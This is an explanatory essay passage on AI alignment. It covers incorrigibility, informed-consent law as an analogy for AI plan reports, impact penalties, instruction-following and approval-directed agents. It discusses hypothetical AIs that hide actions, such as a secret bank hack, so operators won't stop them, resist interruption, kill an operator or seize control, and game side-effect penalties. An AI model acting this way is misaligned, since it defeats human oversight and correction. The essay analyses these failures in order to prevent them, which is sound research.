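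Christiano answered by separating incompetence from incorrigibility. Dai had imagined a user asking an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacking into a bank because it didn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a competence failure that a capable AI would probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hacking secret because it knew the user would otherwise stop it, or if it cut back the usual ways of keeping people informed. He thought designers had a better chance of preventing incorrigibility, because an AI has to do something extra to fail in that way. He also suggested that an AI should list a method's pros and cons while it looks for the method. It should never, for example, work out the fastest way to make toast and leave the drawbacks for later.

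This distinction suggests that an AI reporting a plan should never leave something out because the operator would refuse if she knew. If it predicts that the numb fingers would change her mind, it should mention them for that reason. The AI can follow this rule without deciding whether she would be right to refuse, but the rule doesn't help when the AI has no idea that anyone would mind.

In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano considered a message designed to lead him into a mistake. He thought that recognising such a message takes about as much sophistication as writing it, because an equally capable AI on his side can predict the same effects. If his AI knows everything the sender knows, the sender can't predict which way the message will shift the AI's estimate of what Christiano would conclude after ideal reflection. If the shift were predictable, the AI would already have allowed for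 it.

Christiano listed several complications, the first being that nobody has defined ideal reflection. Another was that an attacker might think of several natural remarks and send Christiano the one that moves him furthest towards X. Christiano's AI could see that the remark favours X but not that the attacker had discarded the others, although after a few such remarks it would notice that the errors all favoured X. Dai worried most about philosophical mistakes that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise.

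If Christiano is right, having a second AI check the report helps, as long as it is as capable as the first and has no stake in the operator's answer. This would work best for factual omissions, such as the donor's refusal, and much less well where the operator has to decide what to value, because the second AI has no agreed standard to check against either.

### What doctors have to tell patients

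Judges have faced a version of this problem for decades, in cases where a patient approves a treatment and the doctor decides what to tell them about it. In 1959, a neurosurgeon operated on a nineteen-year-old typist with back pain, without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. A day later, the patient fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial of his claim and considered how much a doctor has to disclose.

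The D.C. Circuit required doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider significant. It thought discussing every risk would be unrealistic and mostly useless to patients, and it refused to let the profession's customs set the standard. The best rule for patients would make doctors disclose whatever each patient would consider significant, but a doctor would then have to "second-guess the patient", whose ideas about significance the doctor could hardly know. Doctors don't have to mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, so the rule depends on patients' beliefs as well as their values.

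In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court added that a doctor must disclose a risk if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would likely consider it significant. The court took this addition from an Australian case about an operation that could blind a patient's only good eye. The judges held that a percentage alone can't settle whether a risk matters, because that also depends on things like the alternatives and the effect on the patient's life. They wanted doctors to have a conversation with the patient rather than bombard her with technical information and ask for a signature.

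The courts therefore require doctors to know some of the patient's values, but far from all of them. The doctor has to know which risks people generally care about and whatever he or she can reasonably learn about this patient, and the patient weighs the risks. Lady Hale, one of the judges in Montgomery, wrote that a woman might value natural childbirth enough to accept its dangers or might prefer to avoid them, and that doctors should respect either choice.

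In both cases, the doctor kept quiet partly because of what the patient might decide. The neurosurgeon thought that mentioning paralysis might put people off surgery they needed. Mrs Montgomery was diabetic, which gave her a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell patients about this risk because most of them would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was severely injured. The obstetrician knew enough about what patients cared about, and she used that knowledge to decide what to withhold. Both courts ruled that a doctor can't stay silent just to prevent a choice the doctor disagrees with, but they allowed an exception when the information itself would seriously harm the patient.

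The comparison between medicine and AI is encouraging, but it fails in some important places. Telling patients "what a reasonable person would consider significant" seems like a modest requirement because doctors are people. To meet it, an AI would have to learn a large part of human values, though language models have now learned a good deal of that part. Most operations have also been done many times, with the problems recorded, whereas a plan that no human would have thought of may have side effects nobody has recorded.

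Courts judge doctors by what they could reasonably have foreseen, and they do so after somebody has been hurt. A ruling can then change what other doctors tell their patients. If a powerful AI does irreversible damage because of an omission, the damage is just as bad when the omission was reasonable, and there may be no later cases in which to apply the lesson. A patient also consents to risks to her own body, or to her baby's, while an operator may be accepting risks on behalf of millions of people who never see the report. An AI could also test a thousand versions of an explanation on a detailed model of the operator before choosing one, which no doctor does with a patient.

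### Whether explanations improve decisions

The law assumes that people who receive the relevant facts in words they understand can use them to decide well. Experiments on AI advice give some reason to doubt this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice either alone or with an explanation in ordinary language. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warned against treating the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

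An approval scheme needs operators who can tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose half the plans an AI proposes are bad, and operators approve plans as often as these participants followed advice. Then 46.2% of the approved plans would be bad without explanations, and 45.5% with them. Operators given explanations would approve more plans, but their approval would be barely better evidence that a plan was good.

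Experience with AI may help people judge its explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Operators of powerful systems would presumably have experience, but the study compared people who already differed, so it can't show that training would have the same effect.

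Two other experiments found that explanations didn't improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by language models made people rely on the AI more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below that figure. The explanation didn't raise their accuracy any further, but it increased their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81.

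Most of these explanations gave reasons for believing the AI's answer, whereas a report on a plan can list what will happen. The oncologist also knows her own values better than the participants knew the right answers. So the experiments are weak evidence about whether she would reject a plan that openly mentions an unwilling donor, but better evidence about what she might do if the report also argued fluently that the transplant was acceptable.

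## Limiting the task so that fewer values matter

If designers could restrict an AI to plans that affect very little, the AI would need to get fewer of the operator's values right in its filter and its report. In the earlier illustration, a careful operator was fairly safe without any filter when only three things were at stake.

Yudkowsky's reply to the objection relies on limiting the AI's task. On Arbital, a task is something an AI can finish. It takes limited effort and happens in a limited region of space and time, and working harder doesn't keep making the result better. "Cure this patient" can be a task, but "make people healthier" can't, because an AI could go on doing that forever.

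To carry out a task safely, the AI needs a description of the task and some idea of which side effects are acceptable. Describing "cure cancer" well enough that no patients die is still difficult, but Arbital suggests it might be simpler than describing everything people value. The AI also doesn't have to be as powerful as possible, so designers can try to give it only the abilities the task requires. It can ask the user questions before and during the work, provided it notices when something is ambiguous. Arbital claims only that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

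One drawback of a task-directed AI is that its users could be tempted to abuse it every time they gave it an order, whereas people could abuse a sovereign mainly while they were building it.

### The burrito and "do no harm"

In late 2015, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how much easier a bounded task is in the comments below Arbital's page. Yudkowsky compared a sovereign, which decides for itself what would be good in the long term, with what he called an online genie. People give the online genie short-term objectives and check its plan. It then carries out the plan while trying not to affect anything it doesn't need to, and people look at the results before giving it another order.

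Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well without being able to predict what the user would say. He thought Yudkowsky was imagining some way to tell an AI to "do no harm" that didn't involve predicting what the user would call a harm, and he didn't see much hope for that.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of a conservative, low-impact genie that makes a burrito when asked. The genie can't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making a burrito is truly the right thing to do. He thought this genie was plausibly "a LOT easier" to build than an AI that can fully and correctly predict human judgements, though still not easy.

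He would replace "do no harm" with an instruction to avoid needless effects and to report any large ones the genie still expects, so that the operator can check them. He accepted that this would be wasteful, because the genie would avoid some changes that nobody would have minded and ask about others that turned out to be fine. A hospital AI following the rule might refuse to move the patient to a sunnier room, then ask the oncologist whether it may use the last box of gloves. In return, nobody has to build a predictor of harm so reliable that its predictions don't need checking.

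Yudkowsky was uncertain. He put the probability that a sovereign is a lot harder to build at more than 50%, but he also thought nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify and in keeping its goals stable. In that case, a sovereign might be only 1% harder. Christiano conceded that "do no harm" might have been an unfairly ambitious paraphrase, but he still doubted that avoiding needless effects was easier.

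### Conservative concepts and mild optimisation

A genie asked to make a burrito has to know what a burrito is. If it has learned only a rough boundary between burritos and everything else, the easiest object to make inside that boundary might be something strange, such as a tortilla full of toxic paste. Arbital proposes using a conservative concept to prevent this. The AI looks for a fairly simple boundary that includes some example burritos and as little else as possible, so whatever it makes will closely resemble the examples.

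An AI that learns a conservative concept of "burrito" draws a tight boundary around its examples, which gets some human values into the system without anyone stating them. People made the example burritos to be eaten, so none was toxic, and the boundary will probably exclude toxic ones. It won't protect a customer with a peanut allergy if some of the examples contained peanuts. A conservative concept of "cancer treatment" would also exclude a new protein unlike any existing drug, and finding such a protein might be the reason for using a powerful AI.

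Even a bounded goal can lead to unbounded effort. Suppose the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. If making a thousand more brooms would raise its confidence that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%, its expected score would rise by 0.0009 points. If nothing else affects its score, it will make them. Mild optimisation means building an AI that doesn't try that hard, so that when somebody asks for one pink car, it paints one car and stops.

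Quantilisation, a method devised by Jessica Taylor, is one way to do this. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes it as taking an action from the top-scoring share of the options rather than always the best one. Suppose there are a million ordinary plans for treating the patient, and 100 of them are disasters. If the scoring overlooks something important, the top plan might be a disaster, and an AI that always takes the top plan will choose it. An AI that picks at random from the top 1%, which is 10,000 plans, will choose a disaster at most 1% of the time, even if all 100 are in that group. In general, if a share p of the plans are disasters and the AI picks at random from the top share q, the risk is at most p/q.

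This method works even if the AI doesn't know what makes a plan disastrous, but it needs a source of starting plans in which disasters are rare. The risk also accumulates over repeated tasks. If each task has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred tasks is about 63%.

Arbital also describes a "behaviorist genie", which models human minds little or not at all, though it may know enough engineering to build nanotechnology. It would probably be bad at manipulating its operator. But it also couldn't work out where its forecast differs from her expectations, so it would lack one of the better ways of deciding what to report.

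### A way to measure impact

Researchers have developed low impact further than any other tool for limiting the task. Arbital's *Low impact* proposes that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training. A list of bad effects has no such core, and it would cover only the dangers its writers had thought of, so it might fail if the AI became able to affect new things.

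*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists the search for low-impact objectives among its open problems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who works on side effects at DeepMind, described this research as "minimalistic value alignment". In her view, specifying exactly what people want is difficult, but capturing a general rule about what they don't want might be easier.

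Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at each step:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the robot acts, and s′ is the baseline state to compare it with. One possible baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing in that step. The number d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets how much that difference counts.

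Their measure, relative reachability, is based on what the robot can still bring about. Ignoring how long it takes, let R(x; y) be the probability that the robot can get from state x to state y if it tries as hard as it can. If there are N possible states, then

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

When every transition is certain, this is the share of all states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

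One example is a robot with a vase in its way. Suppose the floor has two rows of three squares. The robot starts at the left end of the top row and has to reach the right end of that row, and the vase is on the middle square. Going straight across takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going round by the bottom row takes four. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each move subtracts 1.

A state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is broken. The robot can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. The robot can reach all 11 until it breaks the vase, and then it can never return to the five in which the vase is intact. So d is 5/11 for the move that breaks the vase and 0 for every other move.

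| | Straight across | Round the vase | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus cost of moves | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Share of states lost | 5/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if β is 10 | about 3.5 | 6 | 0 |

The robot goes around the vase whenever β is above 4.4, without needing to be told that people like vases. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with making an omelette, which is impossible without breaking eggs. The robot can't avoid the penalty in that case, so it breaks the eggs as long as the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

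But the calculation would be the same if the vase were an empty cardboard box that the robot could only crush, because it counts all states equally. This can also make later damage seem minor. If there are ten vases, and we ignore the robot's position, breaking the first puts half of all possible combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach. Breaking the second removes another quarter, but breaking the tenth removes only about a thousandth, so a robot that has broken nine vases has little reason to avoid the last one.

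Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. The weights would fix the cardboard box problem, but they would be a partial specification of human values.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the AI a set of other goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. If V_r(s) is the most the AI could achieve on goal r starting from state s, the penalty is the average of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)| over the set. They hope that an AI that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, which nobody has managed to write down. That seems plausible for broad damage, since destroying the hospital would make most goals harder to achieve.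 It is less convincing for a harm like the loss of feeling in one patient's fingers, because hardly any arbitrary goal depends on that feeling.

### What the penalty still leaves to the designers

If the robot's baseline for comparison is the world as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to prevent change, including change it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry person. Robots with either of the penalties just described took the sushi off the belt.

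Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. In a second test, the robot earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase could be destroyed. With this baseline, some versions of the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing in that step avoided both problems in these small simulated worlds, but it isn't always the right comparison. If a car is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the passengers doesn't count as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but such a default is hard to define for every task. They also say that exact relative reachability is impractical to compute in environments more complex than their grid worlds.

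Designers also have to set β, the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that worked best according to the designer's true preferences, which the robot couldn't see. This is a sensible way to test a penalty, but it means that β was chosen by someone who already knew what good behaviour looked like. With a powerful AI, some trial runs might do irreversible damage. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) returned to penalties of this kind and adjusted their strength automatically as an AI made mistakes.

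Arbital describes stranger failures on a larger scale. An AI told to cure cancer with minimum impact might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to how it would have been otherwise. If it treats every disturbance of the weather as equally bad, it may find no reason to avoid causing a hurricane, because even a butterfly disturbs the weather. Each of two AIs could conclude that it has no impact, because the other would do the job if it didn't.

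If an AI cures cancer, patients will notice that they feel better, hospitals will lose income, and the population will grow. If the AI counts these as side effects, it has a reason to prevent them. But if it ignores all the cure's consequences, it will also ignore the consequences of a cure that replicates itself and consumes the biosphere. Arbital concedes that the obvious difference is that people are fine with one set of consequences and not with the other. To detect that difference, the AI would need the values that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

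The AI could instead learn which effects matter, without a separate measure of impact. In the comments on *Low impact*, one participant argued that a good enough learner, used appropriately, would behave at least as well as an AI that had first learned to measure impact. The reply was that designers of limited AI would want to use algorithms they understood, and wouldn't want to make the AI so intelligent that they could assume it would learn all this. Language models have since strengthened the case for learning, because they can often tell which effects people would care about.

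### Whether a measure can do without values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of impact measures in general. In March 2019, he said that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful things.

One of his examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. But it would have run on the same computers and played the same moves, so a measure that ignores values would give it the same score in that world as in ours. Such a measure must therefore either forbid a useful program in our world or permit a catastrophe in the other.

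Alexander Turner, lead author of the paper on attainable utility, replied that a low-impact AI could beat people at Go while leaving them able to beat it, for example by switching it off. He thought that real catastrophes, unlike more benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve their goals. A single loss would make a goal like "never lose to a machine, even once" impossible to achieve, but he didn't think people's goals were like that. Another commenter suggested that some might be, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner thought people want as little extreme suffering as possible, but he doubted that a single instance would ruin everything for them.

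Turner's answer is fairly convincing for catastrophes, but it doesn't help the pianist, who permanently loses something while the rest of the world stays almost the same. An approval scheme has to deal with that kind of harm too, though it can leave more of that work to the oncologist if the measure has already dealt with the worst plans.

Shah also pointed out that a penalty can easily make an AI safe by making it useless. If no plan can earn more than 1 point, doing nothing earns 0, and every action carries a penalty of 2, the AI will never do anything. Shah argued that this absurd penalty met nearly all the criteria Turner had proposed for a good measure, because none of them required the AI to be able to accomplish anything. His more realistic example was an AI asked to design a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that an AI with Turner's penalty either couldn't do this or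 could do it only with settings that would also allow a catastrophe.

Shah said he hadn't proved his claim, but he wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain why the claim didn't apply to it. Turner thought it was much too early to call the problem impossible, since one person had developed his own method in two months. He later suggested, without much confidence, that to get large effects, designers might have to supply either some information about human values or a ready-made way of dividing the world into things.

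Another participant in the debate worried about a different kind of disaster, in which AI makes the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand what is going on. Each AI might do only what somebody asked, so it wasn't clear in what sense the bad outcome would involve more impact than the intended one. Turner replied that limiting how much each system can change the world would at least slow the process down.

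Shah's argument is strongest against a measure that has to keep the world safe on its own. An operator who reviews the plan can supply some of what the measure lacks. Arbital suggests she could list the few further effects she wants, such as patients noticing that they are well, and have the AI minimise all others. Or the AI could use the measure only to decide what to ask her about, starting with the largest effects. She would still have to think of the right exceptions, and the measure would still rank a flood in the hospital far above a forged consent form, but neither method requires anyone to write down all her values.

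### The cost of asking

In a 2015 exchange, Christiano objected that a genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The problem gets worse if people need advice from AI to make those decisions, because the AIs giving the advice will also need people to decide things for them. Christiano warned that the human effort required could grow exponentially, which would be far worse than a hundredfold increase. For example, if each decision led to ten more, there would be 10,000 decisions four levels down.

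Christiano also asked why an AI would need people at all. If it were better than people at everything, including predicting other people, it would not need to consult them. He concluded that the operator in Yudkowsky's scheme supplies an ability the AI lacks, whereas the operator is usually thought to supply the goals. Yudkowsky agreed, at least for early genies. Christiano's own solution is a pseudo-genie, which predicts most of the operator's answers.

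The amount of work needed to review an AI's plans depends on how many tasks people set. It would be very large if AI were running much of the economy, but Yudkowsky had in mind a small number of "pivotal" tasks, each important enough to change humanity's long-term prospects. People might manage to review a few such plans very carefully.

Low impact is hardest to define for the tasks that would make a powerful AI worth the risk. Arbital gives the example of a task that reduces the chance of a hostile AI consuming many galaxies. Reducing that chance is an enormous effect, so an AI that minimised its impact might carry out the task in a way that was less likely to work. The reply is therefore more convincing for tasks involving burritos than for tasks like this one.

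### Doing what the operator means, and checking

A more recent proposal relies less on measuring impact and more on the AI's understanding of language. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) describes an AI whose central goal is to follow its operator's instructions. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, calls this "do what I mean and check". The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, without trying to work out what the operator wants deep down, and it asks before doing anything consequential.

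Herd compares this AI to a good employee. If her boss asks her to increase sales of one product, she won't do it by taking customers away from another, because she realises he may not want that. She may be sure that he longs for a holiday, but she won't clear his calendar for a month without asking. If he tells her to set up a European division, she brings him some possible plans before she spends the budget, since each would have different side effects.

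The good employee has to know a lot about what her boss values, or she wouldn't know which plans to bring him. But she can be wrong about many of the details because she checks with him. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and he thought this might be enough if operators asked plenty of questions and the AI reviewed its own plans before any major action. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that safe instruction-following tolerates much more error than building an AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue as hard as it can.

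Herd's operator would also have the AI help correct itself. She would tell it to be honest, ask how it would interpret various commands, and retrain it if she didn't like the answers. This works only if the AI is already somewhat inclined to follow instructions and improves slowly enough for her to keep up. Herd warned that an AI that took following instructions to extremes might kill its operator after her first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. It might also take over the world to make sure it could carry out all her future orders.

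A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought the approach was harder than he had expected but that developers were even more likely to try it. One problem is that training usually rewards a model for carrying out the latest instruction. This revives Bostrom's worry about stop buttons, because the AI can't finish its current task if someone interrupts it. Designers could make it care more about the next instruction, but an AI that has been switched off can't follow that one either. So Herd suggests ranking the goals, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second, and the current task third. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack.

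Designers also have to settle whose instructions count, as with any pointer to a person's judgement. Herd was particularly worried about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), because training a model to obey more strongly could also make it obey the wrong people. One reader objected that a far more capable AI might not share this weakness of current models. Herd agreed that this was possible but didn't want to count on it.

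Even an AI that obeys only its rightful operator can do great harm if she gives it foolish or malicious orders. Herd expects this danger to grow as more people get control of powerful AI. Requiring the operator's approval does not protect against this, since an operator who wants to hurt someone will approve the plan.

This is one reason developers don't rely on instructions alone. Herd describes current models as having roughly four training objectives: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests, and solving hard problems. Training a model to refuse requests brings in values that the user can't waive. Herd thinks the mixture is risky because an AI that remembers its own conclusions about how to interpret conflicting goals could gradually change what it is trying to do. He would prefer an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, as the researcher Max Harms has proposed,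 but he doubts that developers will adopt it.

In the comments, one reader argued that perfect instruction-following may amount to having the operator's values, because people want an AI that does what they mean, and what they mean depends on what they value. Herd accepted that following instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of those values. But he thought instruction-following was much more tolerant of mistakes, because the operator can explain further and the AI can ask.

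Another reader doubted that an operator's values always determine what she means. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may really want to stop, or may really want to smoke and be trying to quit only because of what other people think. An AI told to buy cigarettes could ask which is true, but the smoker may not know.

A third reader thought harm to other people was the harder problem. This reader argued that as AI becomes more capable, there will be too many ways to misuse it for developers to forbid each one, so the AI will have to weigh the consequences for others itself. To do that, it must understand human values and apply them well. Herd had assumed that developers would keep instructions dominant over values because they would be reluctant to lose the ability to correct the AI. But he conceded that they might mix the two, and that values could come to dominate "by accident or on purpose".

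## Using the operator's predicted judgement as the standard

A genie and Herd's instruction-following AI both need a person to give them orders and answer their questions. Christiano's approval-directed agent would take up much less of the operator's time.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* sets out an idea of Christiano's from 2014. He calls the AI Arthur and the operator Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating R(a) that Hugh would give each possible action a if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)]. The rule refers to Hugh's judgement but doesn't describe it, so Arthur has to work out its content by predicting Hugh.

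Christiano imagined a program that could assign a probability to any English sentence. Designers could use it to predict how Hugh would answer the question "how good is action a, on a scale from 0 to 1?" if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Assuming such a program was generous in 2014, but a language model can now attempt the prediction. Christiano preferred a few hours to a very long time because long reflection might change Hugh, for example by making him care less about the real world or convincing him that he was living in a simulation.

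### The weaker judge sets the limit

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which looks for moves that win, Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think are good. If Hugh is a club player, he may give a low rating to a brilliant sacrifice that he doesn't understand.

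Hugh could make decisions of that quality himself, but he still has reasons to use Arthur. His part in the rating process is only hypothetical, so he can oversee many Arthurs and still have free time. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real Hugh could, with powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions. In a chess game, he could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second and Hugh would think carefully about each one, Arthur could be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano also expected Arthur to help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, which could then help Hugh oversee the next one.

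These additions make Arthur more capable but make Hugh harder to predict. An oncologist's records show what she decided in ten minutes with the information she had. Nobody has seen what she would decide with a hundred assistants and hindsight, so an AI would have to infer it from some theory of what she was trying to achieve.

### Why the mistakes might be mild

Christiano's main argument for the design is that it should fail gracefully. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and would only glance at actions before rating them. Arthur then behaves in a lacklustre way, and Hugh soon notices. An AI given slightly wrong goals, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem and work against its designers.

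If the hospital's AI aims to shrink tumours, it has a reason to conceal any harm that would lead the oncologist to stop the treatment. If it instead aims to do whatever she would approve of, it could still misjudge her view of numb fingers and harm the patient by choosing the wrong drug. But it would have no reason to conceal the harm, because she wouldn't approve of that.

Arthur also relies on Hugh's values rather than holding its own. An AI that wants X generally wants to go on wanting X, so a mistake in X can become permanent. But whether Arthur keeps its way of making decisions, changes how it reasons, or gets a new overseer depends on what Hugh would approve of. If Hugh learns something and changes his mind, Arthur's standard changes too, so the designers don't have to settle every question before they switch Arthur on.

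Arthur might still end up with a detailed model of Hugh's values. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano asks the reader to imagine trying to win an alien's approval. A sensible strategy would be to watch what the aliens do, infer what they want, and help them get it. Researchers call the inference step inverse reinforcement learning. Arthur could do the same with people, and would need only a few examples of actual approval to confirm that people tend to approve of actions that get them what they want.

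Arthur would use that model only to predict approval. If it expected Hugh to object to something the model recommended, it would follow the expected objection. This is meant to avoid the problem of fully updated deference, where an AI stops listening to people once it has learned all it can about their values. But Arthur needs a way to predict the objection without relying on the same model. For example, the AI that could explain the oncologist's decisions only in terms of survival and pain wouldn't expect her to object on behalf of a pianist.

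Hugh will rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and Arthur may find those actions when he looks for the highest rating. Christiano's remedy is for Arthur to apply his rule to his own thinking as well. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool him, so Arthur wouldn't start one. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like this without goal-directed behaviour somewhere inside it.

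### Crossing the bridge

Even if Arthur predicts Hugh well, a badly chosen rating scale can make Arthur reckless. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If the alternative is a detour, and Hugh's policy is to rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, because it is the best action if the bridge holds. The detour is best only if the bridge collapses, so its expected rating is 0.01, and Arthur drives onto the bridge.

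Now suppose the ratings reflect how good each result would be. A safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0, and the detour, which is a minor nuisance, gets 0.995.

| Rating policy | Action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, others get 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
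| | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Arthur takes the detour this time. It does so whenever Hugh would rate the detour as less than 1% as bad as a collapse.

The hospital's AI could make the same mistake with the drug it was 60% sure about in the off-switch game. If the oncologist rates the better option 1 and the other 0, the drug's expected rating is 0.6 and that of doing nothing is 0.4. The AI therefore gives the patient the drug, although the drug's expected value is −2.

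Hugh could also rate Arthur's action by what Arthur knew at the time, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do this and also make his ratings reflect the stakes. Both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

So the operator's ratings have to reflect how much each outcome matters. This brings back part of value specification, because Hugh could approve or reject a plan without saying how much worse a collapse would be than a longer drive. He still has to specify much less than a complete list of human values, since he only has to compare the outcomes of this journey. But Arthur has to predict that comparison quite accurately. If it thinks Hugh would rate the detour 0.985 instead of 0.995, it crosses the bridge.

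Christiano suggested that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes want Arthur to consult him directly, even if Arthur already knows what he would say. Arthur would then also ask when it only thinks it knows.

### The pseudo-genie

Christiano used the pseudo-genie to make a more limited argument for prediction in his 2015 exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital. A pseudo-genie is a modified version of a genie that behaves safely when it can consult a person. Each time the original genie would have asked a question, the pseudo-genie asks it only with some small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the answer and continues as if the person had given it. If the probability is 1%, a job that would have required 10,000 answers requires about 100.

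His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it predicts inaccurately or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. His strong claim was that if the operator behaves sensibly, a catastrophic failure would require an obviously and badly wrong prediction. He set aside one strange exception, in which the AI suspects it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the operator. It might then make absurd predictions about what the operator will say.

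Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that replacing the person with a prediction changed nothing else. But it could change what the operator remembers. If the AI has only simulated asking her the last 99 questions and then puts the next one to her directly, she hasn't seen the conversation that led up to it. A genie might have been safe partly because the operator remembered its earlier questions.

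He mainly doubted that the genies people would want to build could reliably predict their operators at the most critical points, so he expected most attempts to turn them into pseudo-genies to fail there. High average accuracy doesn't remove this doubt, because a model that predicts an oncologist correctly in 99% of ordinary cases may do much worse on a treatment no human has thought of, which is when her answer matters most.

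To argue against the strong claim, Yudkowsky imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the person is appalled, because to them red is nothing like white, but the guess was reasonable given the AI's evidence. The hidden contents of the barrels represent the parts of human judgement that earlier answers don't determine. Yudkowsky thought people should stay involved precisely because even a good model might fail to predict what they find objectionable.

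He also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a human operator would make some important remark at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. In any one round, the best guess is that she won't make it, so an AI that always acts on the most likely answer will leave it out all 100 times. The result is a catastrophe, even though each prediction was reasonable.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that if the remark still hasn't come by the last round, a good predictor will know that it is due. But there may be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones. The designers could have the AI draw its answers at random in proportion to their probability. If the remark had an independent 1% chance in each round, it would then come up at least once in 100 rounds about 63% of the time, rather than never. But this works only if the AI estimates that 1% chance roughly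 correctly.

### A plan the operator would approve by mistake

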